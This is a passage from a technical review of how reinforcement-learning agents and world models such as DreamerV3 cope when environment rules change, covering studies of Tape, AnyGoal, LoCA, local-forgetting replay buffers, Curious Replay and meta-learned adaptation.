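Three neighbouring cells can show eight patterns. A rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules, and the rule's number $z$ encodes the eight choices in binary. If $\tilde x_i$ is the colour of cell $i$ after the flip, its new colour is

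$$x'_i = \left\lfloor \frac{z}{2^{k_i}} \right\rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad k_i = 4\tilde x_{i-1} + 2\tilde x_i + \tilde x_{i+1}$$

Rule 4 is 00000100 in binary, so only pattern 2 (white, black, white) produces a black cell. Rule 30 is 00011110, so patterns 1 to 4 each produce one. The table shows one step on a shorter tape of eight cells, where the agent flips the fifth cell.

| Stage | Cells |
|---|---|
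| Before the step | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After the flip | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| After the update, rule 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| After the update, rule 30 | 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |

Under rule 4 the agent wins, even though its flip added a black cell. Under rule 30 the same flip leaves three black cells, two of them in new places. The agent sees the tape and the time but not the rule, so the screen looks the same beforehand in both cases.

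Each training episode in Tape uses one rule throughout, chosen at random from a training set. Thirty other rules appear only in the test. Tape is therefore a hidden-parameter family like Mars, except that its agents are trained under many rules instead of one.

Comparing the tape before and after one update usually reveals the whole rule, because most random tapes of 32 cells contain all eight patterns. But the agent has to remember the previous tape to make the comparison, and the deep Q-network (DQN) and PPO agents in the test see only the current one. The DreamerV3-style agent has a recurrent state, so it could in principle work out the rule.

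### How often the agents succeeded

Pan trained 20 copies of each agent for 200,000 steps and tested them on 20 episodes per rule. The last column of the table is the fall in success divided by the success rate on familiar rules.

| Agent | Familiar rules | Held-out rules | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7.3% | 4.8% | 2.6 | 35% |
| PPO | 7.0% | 4.2% | 2.8 | 40% |
| DreamerV3-style | 6.2% | 3.6% | 2.6 | 42% |
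| Belief-tracking agent | 27.3% | 20.2% | 7.2 | 26% |

(Some differences are off in the last digit because of rounding.) In points, the DreamerV3-style agent loses no more than DQN, and the belief-tracking agent loses by far the most. In relative terms, the order is reversed. The relative fall is the better measure because an agent that succeeds in 6% of episodes cannot lose 7 points. By that measure, the DreamerV3-style agent did slightly worse than the two agents without a world model, though its difference from PPO is too small to mean much.

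The belief-tracking agent starts by giving every candidate rule the same probability. After each step it compares what happened with what each rule would have produced:

$$p_{t+1}(z) \propto p_t(z)\;\mathbf{1}\big[s_{t+1} = F_z(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $F_z$ flips the chosen cell and applies rule $z$, and the bracket is 1 if the result matches the new tape and 0 if it doesn't. (In practice, the agent gives rules that fail to match a tiny weight instead of 0.) It then picks the flip with the highest value of

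$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(s', g)\big] + 0.25\,\mathrm{IG}(a)$$

where dist is the share of cells that still differ from the goal $g$ after the next step, and IG, the information gain, is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the rule. The agent is a simple approximation to the best policy for an epistemic POMDP, since it values a move partly for what the move will reveal.

It scores 20.2% on held-out rules, more than five times the DreamerV3-style agent's 3.6%. However, Pan built in how each candidate rule works, so this agent only has to find the right one, whereas the other agents have to learn from experience that cells depend on their neighbours at all. Its score shows what an agent could gain from identifying the rule, but not that ordinary training could teach an agent to do so.

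For comparison, Pan ran a planner that knows the current rule. At each step it tries 512 random sequences of eight flips, picks the best and makes its first flip. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes, slightly less than the belief-tracking agent on held-out rules. Since that agent had to discover the rule, the planner must plan badly, and 18.7% is not a ceiling on performance.

### Are the held-out rules just harder?

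The Tape results don't include a natively trained agent for comparison, so the fall in success could come from transfer loss, greater difficulty or both. Difficulty is a serious possibility. Pan chose the held-out rules to be as varied as possible, and 22 of the 30 were chaotic, meaning they keep producing irregular patterns. In a small separate run with one episode for each held-out rule, the planner that knows the rule won only 2 of 30 episodes, and none of the 22 under chaotic rules. Some rules also make the goal impossible. Rule 255, for example, turns every cell black whatever the agent does.

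The belief-tracking agent's 26% fall may indicate how much of the loss comes from the held-out rules being harder. Pan tried the agent with only the training rules as candidates and with all the rules, but does not specify which version produced the published result. If it had all the rules, it could usually identify a held-out rule as quickly as a familiar one, so most of its fall would come from the harder rules. Much of the 35% to 42% that the other agents lost would then come from difficulty too.

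More basically, the agents barely learned the game. Rule 204 leaves every cell as it is, so an agent only has to flip each black cell once, which never takes more than 32 steps. Yet two enhanced versions of DQN never won when trained on rule 204 alone. When trained on other single rules, they won almost every episode under rules 0 and 4 but none under the other four rules Pan tried. An average success rate of about 7% may therefore mean that the agents mastered a few easy rules and failed at nearly everything else.

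Pan also reports a "final distance", the share of cells that are wrong at the end of an episode. In every row of the main results it equals one minus the success rate, so it adds no evidence. Pan explains the match by saying that failed episodes end with nearly all cells wrong. That can't be right, because in the same results DQN finishes within 10% of the goal in 13.2% of episodes under familiar rules. Even if all its other episodes ended with every cell wrong, the average distance would be at most 0.874, but the published figure is 0.927.

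*TAPE* is a single-author preprint, and its Dreamer agent is a re-implementation that Pan describes as representative of the family. The transfer loss may still be real, because the fall appears in every kind of agent and is very unlikely to be chance with twenty training runs per agent. But the result is much weaker evidence about a competent DreamerV3 than the Mars experiment is, even though Tape isolates the rule far better.

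### A poor model before the rule changed

For the DreamerV3-style agent, Pan measured prediction error as well as success. The average one-step error was 0.12 under familiar rules and 0.15 under held-out rules, and the error grew about fourfold over a 16-step rollout. The simulation lemma shows that errors can grow in this way. The agent benefited little from imagining more than 10 steps ahead.

The error rose by only a quarter, from 0.12 to 0.15, so most of it was there before the rule changed. Pan does not give the unit. If the error is the share of cells predicted wrongly, the model missed about four cells out of 32 under familiar rules and about five under new ones. On that reading, an error four times as large as 0.12 would be 0.48, hardly better than guessing each cell by tossing a coin.

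An actor trained on such rollouts would be learning from something close to noise, whichever rule applied. Pan suggests that the agent's errors compound under an unfamiliar rule. That may be true, but they evidently compound under familiar rules too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Mirrored, rotated and stretched rooms

In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) tested predictions without training a policy on them. (This is a different Ghosh from the one behind the epistemic POMDP.) In one environment, two agents share a room on a grid and must open a red door and then a blue one. In another, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, and one has to wait in a side bay.

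Ghosh recorded expert play in which random actions replaced between 1% and 99% of the expert's moves, then trained small networks on these recordings to predict the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. The networks received positions and door states as numbers, so they did not have to interpret images. Ghosh then froze the networks and ran them in seven altered versions of the environment, placing one agent at its goal and the other in each reachable cell in turn, with both acting at random.

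The measure, $\rho$, is a network's error in the altered version divided by its error in the original. A value of 1 means the change did not affect the error. The table shows the results for networks trained with 1% random actions.

| Altered version | What changes | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated, mirrored or stretched room | where walls and doors are | median 1.9 |
| Mirrored corridor | the bay is below instead of above | about 1.0 |
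| Widened bay | the bay is five times wider | position alone, 2.1 to 4.9 |
| Swapped doors | blue open and red closed, never seen in training | 2.4 to 6.4 |
| Wrapped room | a step into a wall leads out of the opposite wall | about 1.0 |

The wrapped room is the only pure rule change, and the networks appear to have handled it perfectly. Ghosh concludes that unfamiliar coordinates cause the large errors and that the learned dynamics are sound. This is plausible for the rotated and stretched rooms, but the result from the wrapped room is too weak to support it. A frozen network trained only on agents stopping at walls has no basis for predicting that they now reappear on the other side. The new rule also applies only when an agent steps forward while facing a wall. Stepping forward is one of seven possible actions, so at least six in seven random actions give the same result as before. A network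 could therefore be wrong about every step into a wall and still have an average error close to the original.

The widened bay adds 96 cells that agents could not reach in training, and an average over all cells can hide how large the errors there are. In the cells that both versions share, the overall error was no higher than before, but in the new cells the median error was 36 times the level in the shared cells for one network and 75 times for another.

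One of Ghosh's main findings is that random actions in training helped the networks predict unfamiliar behaviour but made them transfer worse to rearranged rooms. The median ratio of error in a rearranged room to error in the original room rose from 1.9 with 1% random actions to 5.3 with 99%. But this ratio also rises when error in the original room falls, and for one network that error fell from 1.04 to 0.05. At the median ratios, the same network's error in a rearranged room would have fallen too, from about 2.0 to about 0.3. The median therefore doesn't show that random actions made predictions in rearranged rooms worse, though they may have done so in some rooms, since some individual ratios were much higher.

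### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

A model may also fail when neither the rules nor the layout has changed. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of four tasks and tested them on eight new tasks with the same physics. Every position and action in the new tasks was within the range of the recordings, but their combinations were rare or missing.

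In Push-T, for example, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. When the expert is far from the block, it nearly always moves towards it. A model can therefore fit the recordings by predicting that the agent approaches the block, without using the action at all. If $\pi$ is the expert's policy and $T$ the true dynamics, such a model has learned

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da$$

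which is a forecast of the expert's behaviour. In Avoid-T, a test task in which the agent must move to a corner without touching the block, that forecast is wrong.

To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action $a$ with each action $a'$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, and measured how far the model's output $\phi$ moved:

$$S(s) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} \lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi(s,a') \rVert$$

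A model that ignores the action has a sensitivity of 0. In all four environments, sensitivity was lower where the expert's goal left little choice of action. A low value doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, but we would expect this pattern if models partly learned habits instead of physics.

The researchers then used the models to plan, without a trained policy. The planner repeatedly sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the model rated best and searched around them. The table compares LeWorldModel, which learns from pixels, with a predictor that receives the true positions. "Error" is each model's error over five environment steps, divided by its error on the original task.

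| Task | True positions: error | True positions: success | Pixels: error | Pixels: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 1 | 93% | 1 | 85% |
| Avoid-T: keep away from the block | 1.2 | 100% | 1.4 | 27% |
| Stack-T: place the block across the target | 476 | 71% | 8.0 | 46% |
| Insert-Peg (original) | 1 | 74% | 1 | 27% |
| Extract-Peg: pull the peg out | 54 | 17% | 4.4 | 6% |
| Cube (original) | 1 | 30% | 1 | 31% |
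| Cube-Hop: move the arm, not the cube | 14 | 95% | 23 | 7% |

When given the true positions, the predictor was good enough for tasks that involve only free movement, but it did worse when the arm or pusher had to touch something in an unfamiliar way. Poor predictions explain this drop, although part of it may come from the new tasks being harder, which can't be ruled out because no model was trained on them. In Avoid-T and Cube-Hop, the model that learned from pixels failed where the model given true positions succeeded, which suggests that the problem was in how it processed the images.

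Prediction error was a poor guide to success. In Cube-Hop, the error of the predictor with true positions rose fourteenfold while its success rate tripled. In Stack-T, the error rose 476-fold but started at 0.000005, so it reached only about 0.002. A planner can also reach its goal with a model that is wrong about many things if the model ranks the useful actions correctly.

None of the models was DreamerV3, which collects its own data and explores more widely than an expert. But DreamerV3's experience also becomes one-sided as its policy improves. In Crafter, a skilled agent rarely uses "do" on stone without a pickaxe, so a model trained on skilled play might predict the result badly even under the usual rules.

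### Watching DreamerV3 while its physics changes

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, recorded what a trained DreamerV3 predicts when a rule changes under it. They trained it on simulated robots until it stopped improving. While it then performed its task, they had the world model forecast the next 16 steps at every moment, and later compared the forecasts $\hat x$ with what happened:

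$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \big|\hat x_{t+i} - x_{t+i}\big|$$

They computed the same error for rewards.

One robot, a two-legged walker, walked normally for 500 steps, and the forecasts matched its movements closely. Domberg and Schildbach then increased gravity by 50%. The walker dropped to its knees and fell each time it tried to get up. The prediction error increased with every fall. The reward error also rose clearly, because the model kept forecasting the reward for walking upright.

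In another test, a robot arm held a ball in place, and the model's smoothed prediction error was about 0.4. At step 480 the researchers tripled the gear ratio at the elbow, so that the joint turned further than before for the same command. The error rose to about 1.0. It was largest for the speed of the elbow, while the predictions for the wrist and the base of the arm hardly changed.

The method also worked on a real 600-gram quadcopter, which DreamerV3 flew around a square while someone hit the drone with a broomstick. The forecasts were less accurate than in simulation, but the blow still produced a clear peak in the error. However, a blow is a brief disturbance rather than a change of rule, and the error soon returned to its earlier level.

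These are single runs chosen as illustrations, without rates of missed changes or false alarms. Domberg and Schildbach report that the average error could not distinguish some changes from noise, though the errors in individual variables often could. While the arm was picking up the ball under the usual physics, its error briefly reached 1.5, higher than after the gear change. An alarm set to go off at 0.8 would have caught that change, but it would also have gone off during the normal pickup.

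### From prediction error to an alarm

Later studies use the prediction error to decide whether the world has changed. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) applies a fixed threshold to DreamerV3's observation and reward errors. This was enough for its robots because the errors stayed largely flat after training. The robot arm above would need a more discriminating test.

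*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) instead compares DreamerV3's dynamics loss, the gap between the forecast and the encoder's code, with its own recent average. It uses a cumulative sum, which in its standard form is

$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - \bar e_t - k\big)$$

where $e_t$ is the current error, $\bar e_t$ the recent average and $k$ a margin for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ exceeds a limit. Suppose the average is 0.4, the margin 0.2 and the limit 3. A lasting rise to 1.0 adds 0.4 per step and triggers the alarm at the eighth step, if the average has hardly moved by then. A spike to 1.5 that lasts two steps adds only 1.8, which then drains away. The weakness of this approach is that a slow change can raise the average along with the error and never trigger the alarm.

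For a game like Crafter, a detector based on separate rules may be more suitable. The agent in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) learns symbolic rules that link a state and an action to a result. It infers a change when one rule fails $n$ times in a row, or when predictions keep failing in the same state. The choice of $n$ matters when results are random. Grass in Crafter yields a sapling one time in ten, so a rule that grass yields nothing will fail three times in a row about once in a thousand attempts. In Mars's Task. Dep world, where grass always yields wood, that rule would fail every time.

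Prediction error averaged over the whole screen might miss such a change. When the Crafter-trained agent hits a tree in the Task. Dep world and gets nothing, the screen differs from the model's prediction only by a missing inventory item, which is a few pixels out of 4,096. The reward error is more promising, because the model should predict a reward of 1 for the first piece of wood and the agent receives none.

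Every detector of this kind works only if the agent encounters the change. If lava has become safe but the agent always walks around it, its model's predictions stay correct. An agent can also fail without any unusual prediction error, for instance if its model correctly predicts each step of a pointless walk to where coal used to be.

### Which link fails

| Case | Prediction | Policy | Detection |
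|---|---|---|---|
| Tape, DreamerV3-style agent | poor under familiar rules, slightly worse under new ones | fails, perhaps because of the poor model | not measured |
| Rotated and stretched rooms | fails at unfamiliar coordinates | none | not measured |
| Wrapped room | must fail at the walls, but the average hides it | none | an average error would miss it |
| AnyGoal, tasks with contact | fails even with true positions | none, a planner acts | not measured |
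| AnyGoal, Avoid-T from pixels | fails, probably in reading the picture | none, a planner acts | not measured |
| Walker under stronger gravity | fails | fails | the error rises, but the agent doesn't use it |

The walker is the closest of these cases to DreamerV3 in Mars, because it involves a trained DreamerV3 and a changed rule. The agent contained all the information needed to notice the change, but Domberg and Schildbach had to add the comparison between forecast and outcome.

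The same recording could show whether failures in Mars come from the world model or the actor. In the Task. Dep world, one could log what a Crafter-trained DreamerV3 predicts each time it hits a tree. If it still predicts wood after ten failures, its recurrent state has not adjusted to the evidence. If the prediction changes but the agent keeps hitting the tree, the actor is at fault.

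## Experiments with relearning after the change and training on many rule sets

A frozen agent can't correct its world model, however clearly the prediction errors show that something has changed. Researchers have tried letting the agent keep learning after the change, or varying the rules during training so that a new rule is less surprising. Both have worked in small worlds, but an agent that keeps learning can still miss a single changed rule for millions of steps.

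### A test of whether an agent can replan

A driver who hears that a bridge has closed can replan every trip that crosses it without driving each one first. An agent with an accurate world model should be able to do the same. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of whether agents can, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

The world has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. In the first phase, reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2, and the agent trains until it has mastered the task. The reward for T1 then drops to 1. In the second phase, the agent starts every episode in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it experiences only the new reward. In the third phase, it can move around the whole world again. Actions have the same effects throughout, so the agent has less to relearn than in a Mars world with altered rules.

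Suppose the agent stands 12 steps from both goals, with a discount factor of 0.97. Before the change, T1 is worth about 2.8 from there and T2 about 1.4. Afterwards, T1 is worth only 0.7. The agent should now head for T2, although nothing within 11 steps of the agent has changed.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much of the third phase an agent needs before it does so. At regular intervals they paused training and recorded the share of test episodes, $f_i$, in which the agent reached T2 in time. With $\Delta$ training steps between checks, the LoCA regret is

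$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

An agent that always fails for the first 2,000 steps and always succeeds after that has a regret of 2,000. An ideal model-based agent has a regret of 0, because it works out the new route during the second phase. On a small grid, a simple agent that kept a table of transitions and replanned everywhere had a regret of 0, even when it learned slowly. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, had a regret of about 39,500.

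MuZero did worse than the ideal. On a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to climb a hill, its best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for a simple model-free method called Sarsa(λ). MuZero evidently made some use of its model, but it still needed new experience to find a route it should have been able to work out. With less exploration during its search, its regret rose to 5,930.

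The number of steps a model predicts at once may be part of the reason. On the grid, an agent's regret was 1,680 when its model predicted one step ahead, 24,870 when the model jumped two steps ahead, and 34,770 when it jumped five. Where the agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in between, and after the first phase the model's predictions are based on the old route to T1. The world models of Dreamer agents avoid this problem because they predict one step at a time for a given action, but the critics still have it because they estimate the value of a state under the current policy.

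### Outdated data or forgotten data

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They started test episodes anywhere in the environment and called an agent adaptive only if it came close to the best possible return during the second phase. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 this way on a simulated two-jointed arm, which the agents saw as a 64-by-64-pixel image. Both agents mastered the first task, but neither adapted to the second.

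DreamerV2's world model mispredicted rewards in two ways, depending on what its replay buffer held. This buffer stores past experience, which Dreamer agents sample at random for training. When the buffer kept everything, it still held many visits to T1 from the first phase, and the model went on overestimating the reward there. When Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer at the moment of the change and refilled it with 50 random episodes, the prediction for T1 became correct, but the predictions for the rest of the world became completely wrong. Neural networks tend to forget what they no longer train on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A large buffer prevents this but preserves outdated data, and shrinking the buffer to remove that data allows forgetting again.

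Emptying the buffer probably harms a Dreamer agent in a second way. The agent starts its imagined rollouts from stored moments, so if all of those moments lie near T1, the actor can't train on rollouts that start anywhere else.

The outdated data in a full buffer still made both agents perform poorly in the third phase, even though they could visit the whole world again. A DreamerV3 agent trained in Crafter that continued learning in Mars might have the same difficulty, since its buffer could hold up to a million steps in which trees yield wood.

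A partly corrected plan can also be worse than an outdated one. In a grid version of the test, two agents with unsuitable models or planning mostly moved back and forth and earned no reward, while Sarsa(λ) kept walking to T1 and collected the reward of 1.

### Deleting only the memories near the change

To avoid keeping too much or too little in its buffer, the agent could delete old experience only where it has new experience. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) built such a buffer, called LoFo, in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*.

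The buffer needs a measure of which states are close together. Early in training, the agent plays at random and a small network $f_\theta$ learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and different codes to others. The distance between two states is then

$$d_\theta(s, s_i) = \lVert f_\theta(s) - f_\theta(s_i) \rVert$$

When a new experience arrives, the program finds all stored experiences within a fixed distance of it. If there are already enough of them, it deletes the oldest of them and adds the new one. In the second phase, new experiences near T1 therefore gradually replace the outdated ones, while old experiences near T2 stay in the buffer because the agent never goes near T2.

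With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed the test. At the end of the second phase, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average of its data, so it would predict this value if half the stored visits to T1 came from before the change. With a small ordinary buffer, the prediction for T1 was correct, but the model had forgotten the reward at T2.

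LoFo also needs little memory. In a grid world, it stored about 25,600 experiences, while the best ordinary buffer stored 1.8 million. The agent with the ordinary buffer came close to the best return while the buffer held enough new visits to T1 and enough old visits to everywhere else. Its performance then declined as the old experience dropped out of the buffer.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only rewards, in worlds that are easy to explore by acting at random, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. They point out that if the effects of actions change, the distances between states may change too, so the agent would have to keep relearning its measure of closeness. Their DreamerV2 version blanks out the rewards of outdated moments but may keep the moments themselves in its stored sequences. If it does, the model would go on learning the old effects of actions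 from them.

Closeness may also be the wrong criterion for identifying outdated experiences after a rule change in Crafter. If stone starts yielding diamonds, every stored case of mining stone is outdated, even those from earlier maps that are many actions away from what the agent now sees.

### When lava became harmless

The experimenter in LoCA puts the agent where the change is, but in most games the agent has to get there by itself. Balloch's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, describes an agent that never reached the change. Balloch trained three agents in grid worlds of 8 by 8 cells until they stopped improving, then changed one rule without signaling the change to them.

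Two of the agents were PPO and DreamerV2, which kept learning throughout. The third, WorldCloner, is the rule-based agent that infers a change when its predictions keep failing. It combines a PPO policy with a world model made of rules such as "in front of the locked door with the yellow key, the unlock action opens the door". Each rule's condition is a range of values, such as positions. If WorldCloner observes a known effect in a new place, it widens the range. If the effect differs from what a rule predicts, it splits that rule and adds another for the exception. WorldCloner can therefore correct its model after a single observation, whereas a neural network needs many.

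After its initial training, WorldCloner stops learning until it detects a change. Its policy then trains on a mix of 60% real experience and 40% experience simulated using the corrected rules. The policy did not fully recover when the simulated share was larger. WorldCloner's rule learner has the advantage of receiving objects, colours and positions as symbols.

The table shows how many steps each agent needed after the change to reach 95% of its final reward, averaged over three runs.

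| Rule change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |

DreamerV2 and WorldCloner both relearned faster than PPO in the first two cases. Their results varied so much between runs that the differences between the two methods may be due to chance. WorldCloner needed far less computation. After the change of key, it updated its policy 1.6 million times, compared with 382 million for DreamerV2.

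Relearning was slow for every agent. A game in these worlds lasts at most 640 steps, so DreamerV2 played at least 800 games before it could reliably use the other key.

In several runs, DreamerV2 trained for another 2.5 million steps after the lava became harmless, but it never found the shorter route across it. According to Balloch, its world model kept predicting that the lava would be harmful. This explanation is based on the reward curves, and the predictions were not measured directly, but it fits how the agent learns.

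PPO and WorldCloner, the two agents that did adapt, clearly found the shortcut, but it is uncertain what their figures of 139,000 and 83,000 steps measure. Reaching the goal after $t$ steps earns a reward of $1 - t/640$. The agents earned 0.972 before the change, which means they took about 18 steps, and 0.991 afterwards, which means about 6. The old route therefore already earned 98% of the new maximum and met the 95% threshold from the start.

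### How avoidance prevents correction

DreamerV2's actor trains only on imagined rollouts. If lava kills the agent in those rollouts, the actor learns to avoid lava in the real game too, so the replay buffer receives no new experience of it. The world model then has no new data with which to correct its predictions about lava, and lava continues to kill the agent in later rollouts.

The other two changes break this loop because the old route stops working. An agent that walks onto newly deadly lava dies, and one with the wrong key stays outside a locked door. Both failures produce the data needed to correct the model. In general, an agent that wrongly expects a benefit will discover the mistake when it tries to collect the benefit, but one that wrongly expects harm may never get close enough to find out.

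Balloch suggests that PPO and WorldCloner learned to cross the safe lava because their behaviour kept varying slightly. PPO learns directly from real play, so if it steps onto the lava by accident and reaches the goal sooner, that step becomes more likely. In DreamerV2, a similar accident would add one case of safe lava to a buffer containing many deadly ones, and the actor would not learn from it until the model's prediction had changed.

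In a single game, an agent should cross the lava untested only if it is at least 98% sure that the lava is safe, because the shortcut adds only 0.019 to the reward and dying loses 0.972. But 2.5 million steps amount to more than 100,000 games of 18 steps, and a fatal test loses only one of them. A single test would therefore raise the expected total reward even if the probability that the lava had become safe were one in a thousand. The lava calculation in the theory section counted the benefit of a test within one game only, whereas here the benefit extends over all later games.

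General-purpose exploration methods did not reliably solve the problem. Balloch added ten of them to PPO and measured reward before and during adaptation on a combined scale. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the agent's network weights, had the highest average when the key changed and when lava became deadly. But it did worst when lava became harmless, scoring 0.77 against 0.97 for PPO alone. The best method in that case, which encourages diverse behaviour, also scored 0.97. Harmless lava causes no drop in reward, so nothing prompts the agent to explore more.

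### Replaying what the model predicts badly

An agent that collects data about a change may still take a long time to learn from it. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which an agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball was placed in it. The agent was Plan2Explore, a version of DreamerV2 that seeks out situations where its model's predictions are uncertain, so it should have approached the ball. Yet it took ten times as long to interact with the ball as it did when the ball was there from the start.

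Kauvar and colleagues traced the delay to the replay buffer. Dreamer agents normally sample all stored experiences with equal probability, and ten thousand steps after the ball appears, only about 2% of the buffer comes from the new situation. The model therefore learns about the ball slowly, and until it represents the ball better, the agent can't plan to approach the ball and collect better data.

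Their method, Curious Replay, gives each stored experience $i$ a priority

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

and draws experiences in proportion to it. Here $v_i$ counts how often the agent has already trained on the experience, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the world model's loss on it. With the published settings, $c = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.7$. The first term is 10,000 after one replay but only about 8 after 21, so new experience dominates at first. After that the second term takes over. An experience with a loss of 100 adds 25 to the priority and one with a loss of 10 adds 5, so the agent returns more often to whatever its model still predicts badly.

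With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times as fast as before. The method also helped when actions began to have different effects. Kauvar and colleagues restricted the movements of three simulated bodies, including a running cheetah, and removed the restrictions after 500,000 steps. After another 250,000 steps, DreamerV2 had an average return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it.

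In ordinary Crafter, DreamerV3 scored 19.4% with Curious Replay, compared with 14.5% with uniform replay. Each term of the formula also helped on its own, with scores of 17.3% for the loss term and 16.2% for the count term. The 14.5% is a published result rather than a new run, so software differences may account for part of the gap. DreamerV2, for example, scored 11.7% in the paper's own runs, compared with a published score of 10.0%.

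Crafter's rules don't change, so this score doesn't measure adaptation to new rules. Kauvar and colleagues regard each newly discovered resource as a new phase of the game. An agent that has just made its first stone pickaxe has very little experience with one, and Curious Replay trains the model on that experience more often. This raised the success rate for difficult achievements such as collecting iron.

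A later test on DreamerV3 itself showed a smaller benefit. Balloch trained it to control a simulated walker and then changed the length of the walker's thighs. DreamerV3 adapted to shorter thighs about 1.5 times as fast with Curious Replay as with uniform replay. It adapted equally fast with a method that builds on Curious Replay and also selects separate data for the actor and the critic.

Better replay can't solve the problem of the harmless lava, because an agent can only replay what it has experienced. Outdated data might also cause trouble. Once the model has learned a new rule, old experiences that contradict it have a high loss, which would raise their priority whenever the agent trains on them. Kauvar and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for changed rewards like those in LoCA.

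### Telling the world model what has changed

The second remedy is to train the agent in many versions of a world before the change. Prasanna, Farid and colleagues tried this with DreamerV3 in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), using two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and making a two-legged robot walk (Walker). The researchers varied gravity in both tasks, pole length in CartPole and motor strength in Walker.

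Their agent receives the context, $c$, which consists of the true values of these parameters. The context enters the recurrent state,

$$h_t = f(a_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, h_{t-1}, c)$$

and also the decoder, the reward and continue predictors, the actor and the critic. The model can therefore imagine the same moment under different conditions, for example with a longer pole.

Prasanna and colleagues compared this agent with three others. The first trained under a single default setting. The second was an ordinary DreamerV3 that trained under 100 settings without being told which applied. The third also trained under 100 settings but received the context only as part of each observation. The table shows results for agents that learned from images. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches a DreamerV3 trained in the test setting or the nearest available one, so any shortfall from 100% is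 roughly the transfer loss.

| Training | CartPole: both in range | CartPole: one outside | CartPole: both outside | Walker: both in range | Walker: one outside | Walker: both outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | 90% | 21% | 4% | 92% | 57% | 50% |
| Many settings, context unknown | 100% | 70% | 15% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| Many settings, context in the observation | 100% | 78% | 26% | 97% | 82% | 72% |
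| Many settings, context throughout the model | 100% | 83% | 33% | 99% | 84% | 69% |

Training on varied settings alone brought much of the improvement. In CartPole, a DreamerV3 agent without access to the context still matched native training as long as the parameters stayed within the training range. It may have learned to identify the setting from its observations during the episode. Access to the context helped further, particularly outside the training range, but when both CartPole parameters were outside it, even the best agent lost two-thirds of its advantage over random play.

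Much of that loss comes from the image rather than the physics. The same best agent kept over 99% of its performance with both parameters outside the range when it received positions and speeds instead of images. An image-based agent trained under a single gravity kept 94% under gravities outside the range, which change how the pole moves but not how it looks. An image-based agent trained with a single pole length kept only 6% with lengths outside the range.

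The method currently requires someone to measure the change and tell the agent. That would be realistic for a robot that can weigh its load, but not for a player who has to discover that tables require diamonds. Prasanna and colleagues also restrict the method to continuous quantities, noting that generalisation to unseen values of discrete parameters isn't well defined. An agent trained under weak and strong gravity can extend the pattern to stronger gravity, but there is no comparable pattern from "trees yield wood" to "trees yield stone".

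### Training an agent to find out the rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) on changes closer to those in Mars. AdA plays in a three-dimensional world whose rules vary from task to task. A typical rule is that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube replaces both. The agent knows its goal, but the rules may be partly hidden, or hidden so completely that it is told only that a rule exists.

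AdA gets several trials of 75 to 300 steps at each task. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory until it moves to another task. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the agent's total reward over all of a task's trials, so what it learns by experimenting in the first trial can help it in later ones. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because the slow learning of the weights produces a faster kind of learning in the agent's memory. At test time the weights are frozen and only the memory changes.

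The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks. With more than one trial, it improved on over 80% of them, and it kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training. In one task, where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, AdA first tried different combinations and then repeated the successful one more efficiently. By the eighth trial, it did almost as well as a version whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks.

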